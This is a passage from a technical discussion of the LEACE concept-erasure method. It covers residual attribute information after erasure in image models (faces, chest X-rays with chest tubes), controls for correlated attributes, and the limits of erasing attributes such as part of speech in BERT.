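LEACE makes this difference zero, so if $\beta$ is not zero, then $m_1 = m_0$ and the linear signal for the task is gone. If some of that signal remains, $Z$ must still be linearly readable among items with the same $W$.

He and colleagues found such remaining information in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. In chest X-rays, the permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the private attribute was the presence of a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, although an attack on the embeddings alone predicted it less well than the diagnosis did, which might suggest that the erasure had worked. Their proposed variant, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis, recovered most of the lost accuracy on the permitted task.

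When a test erases one attribute to see whether a model uses it, performance may drop because a correlated attribute was partly erased too. If genre and theatre name usually occur together, erasing genre also removes some of the information about theatres. Erasing random directions doesn't control for this, because they have no special connection with theatres. A better control is to erase genre separately among sentences with and without a theatre name and check whether performance still drops.

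Erasure also has no clear meaning for some attributes. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only on a disease-detection dataset, where 0 means that a symptom is absent. It doesn't use LEACE for attributes such as gender and occupation, which can take other values but have no value that means absence. Part of speech raises the same problem because every word in a sentence has one. Erasing it produces vectors unlike any that BERT processed in training, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar vectors rather than from BERT's normal use of grammar.
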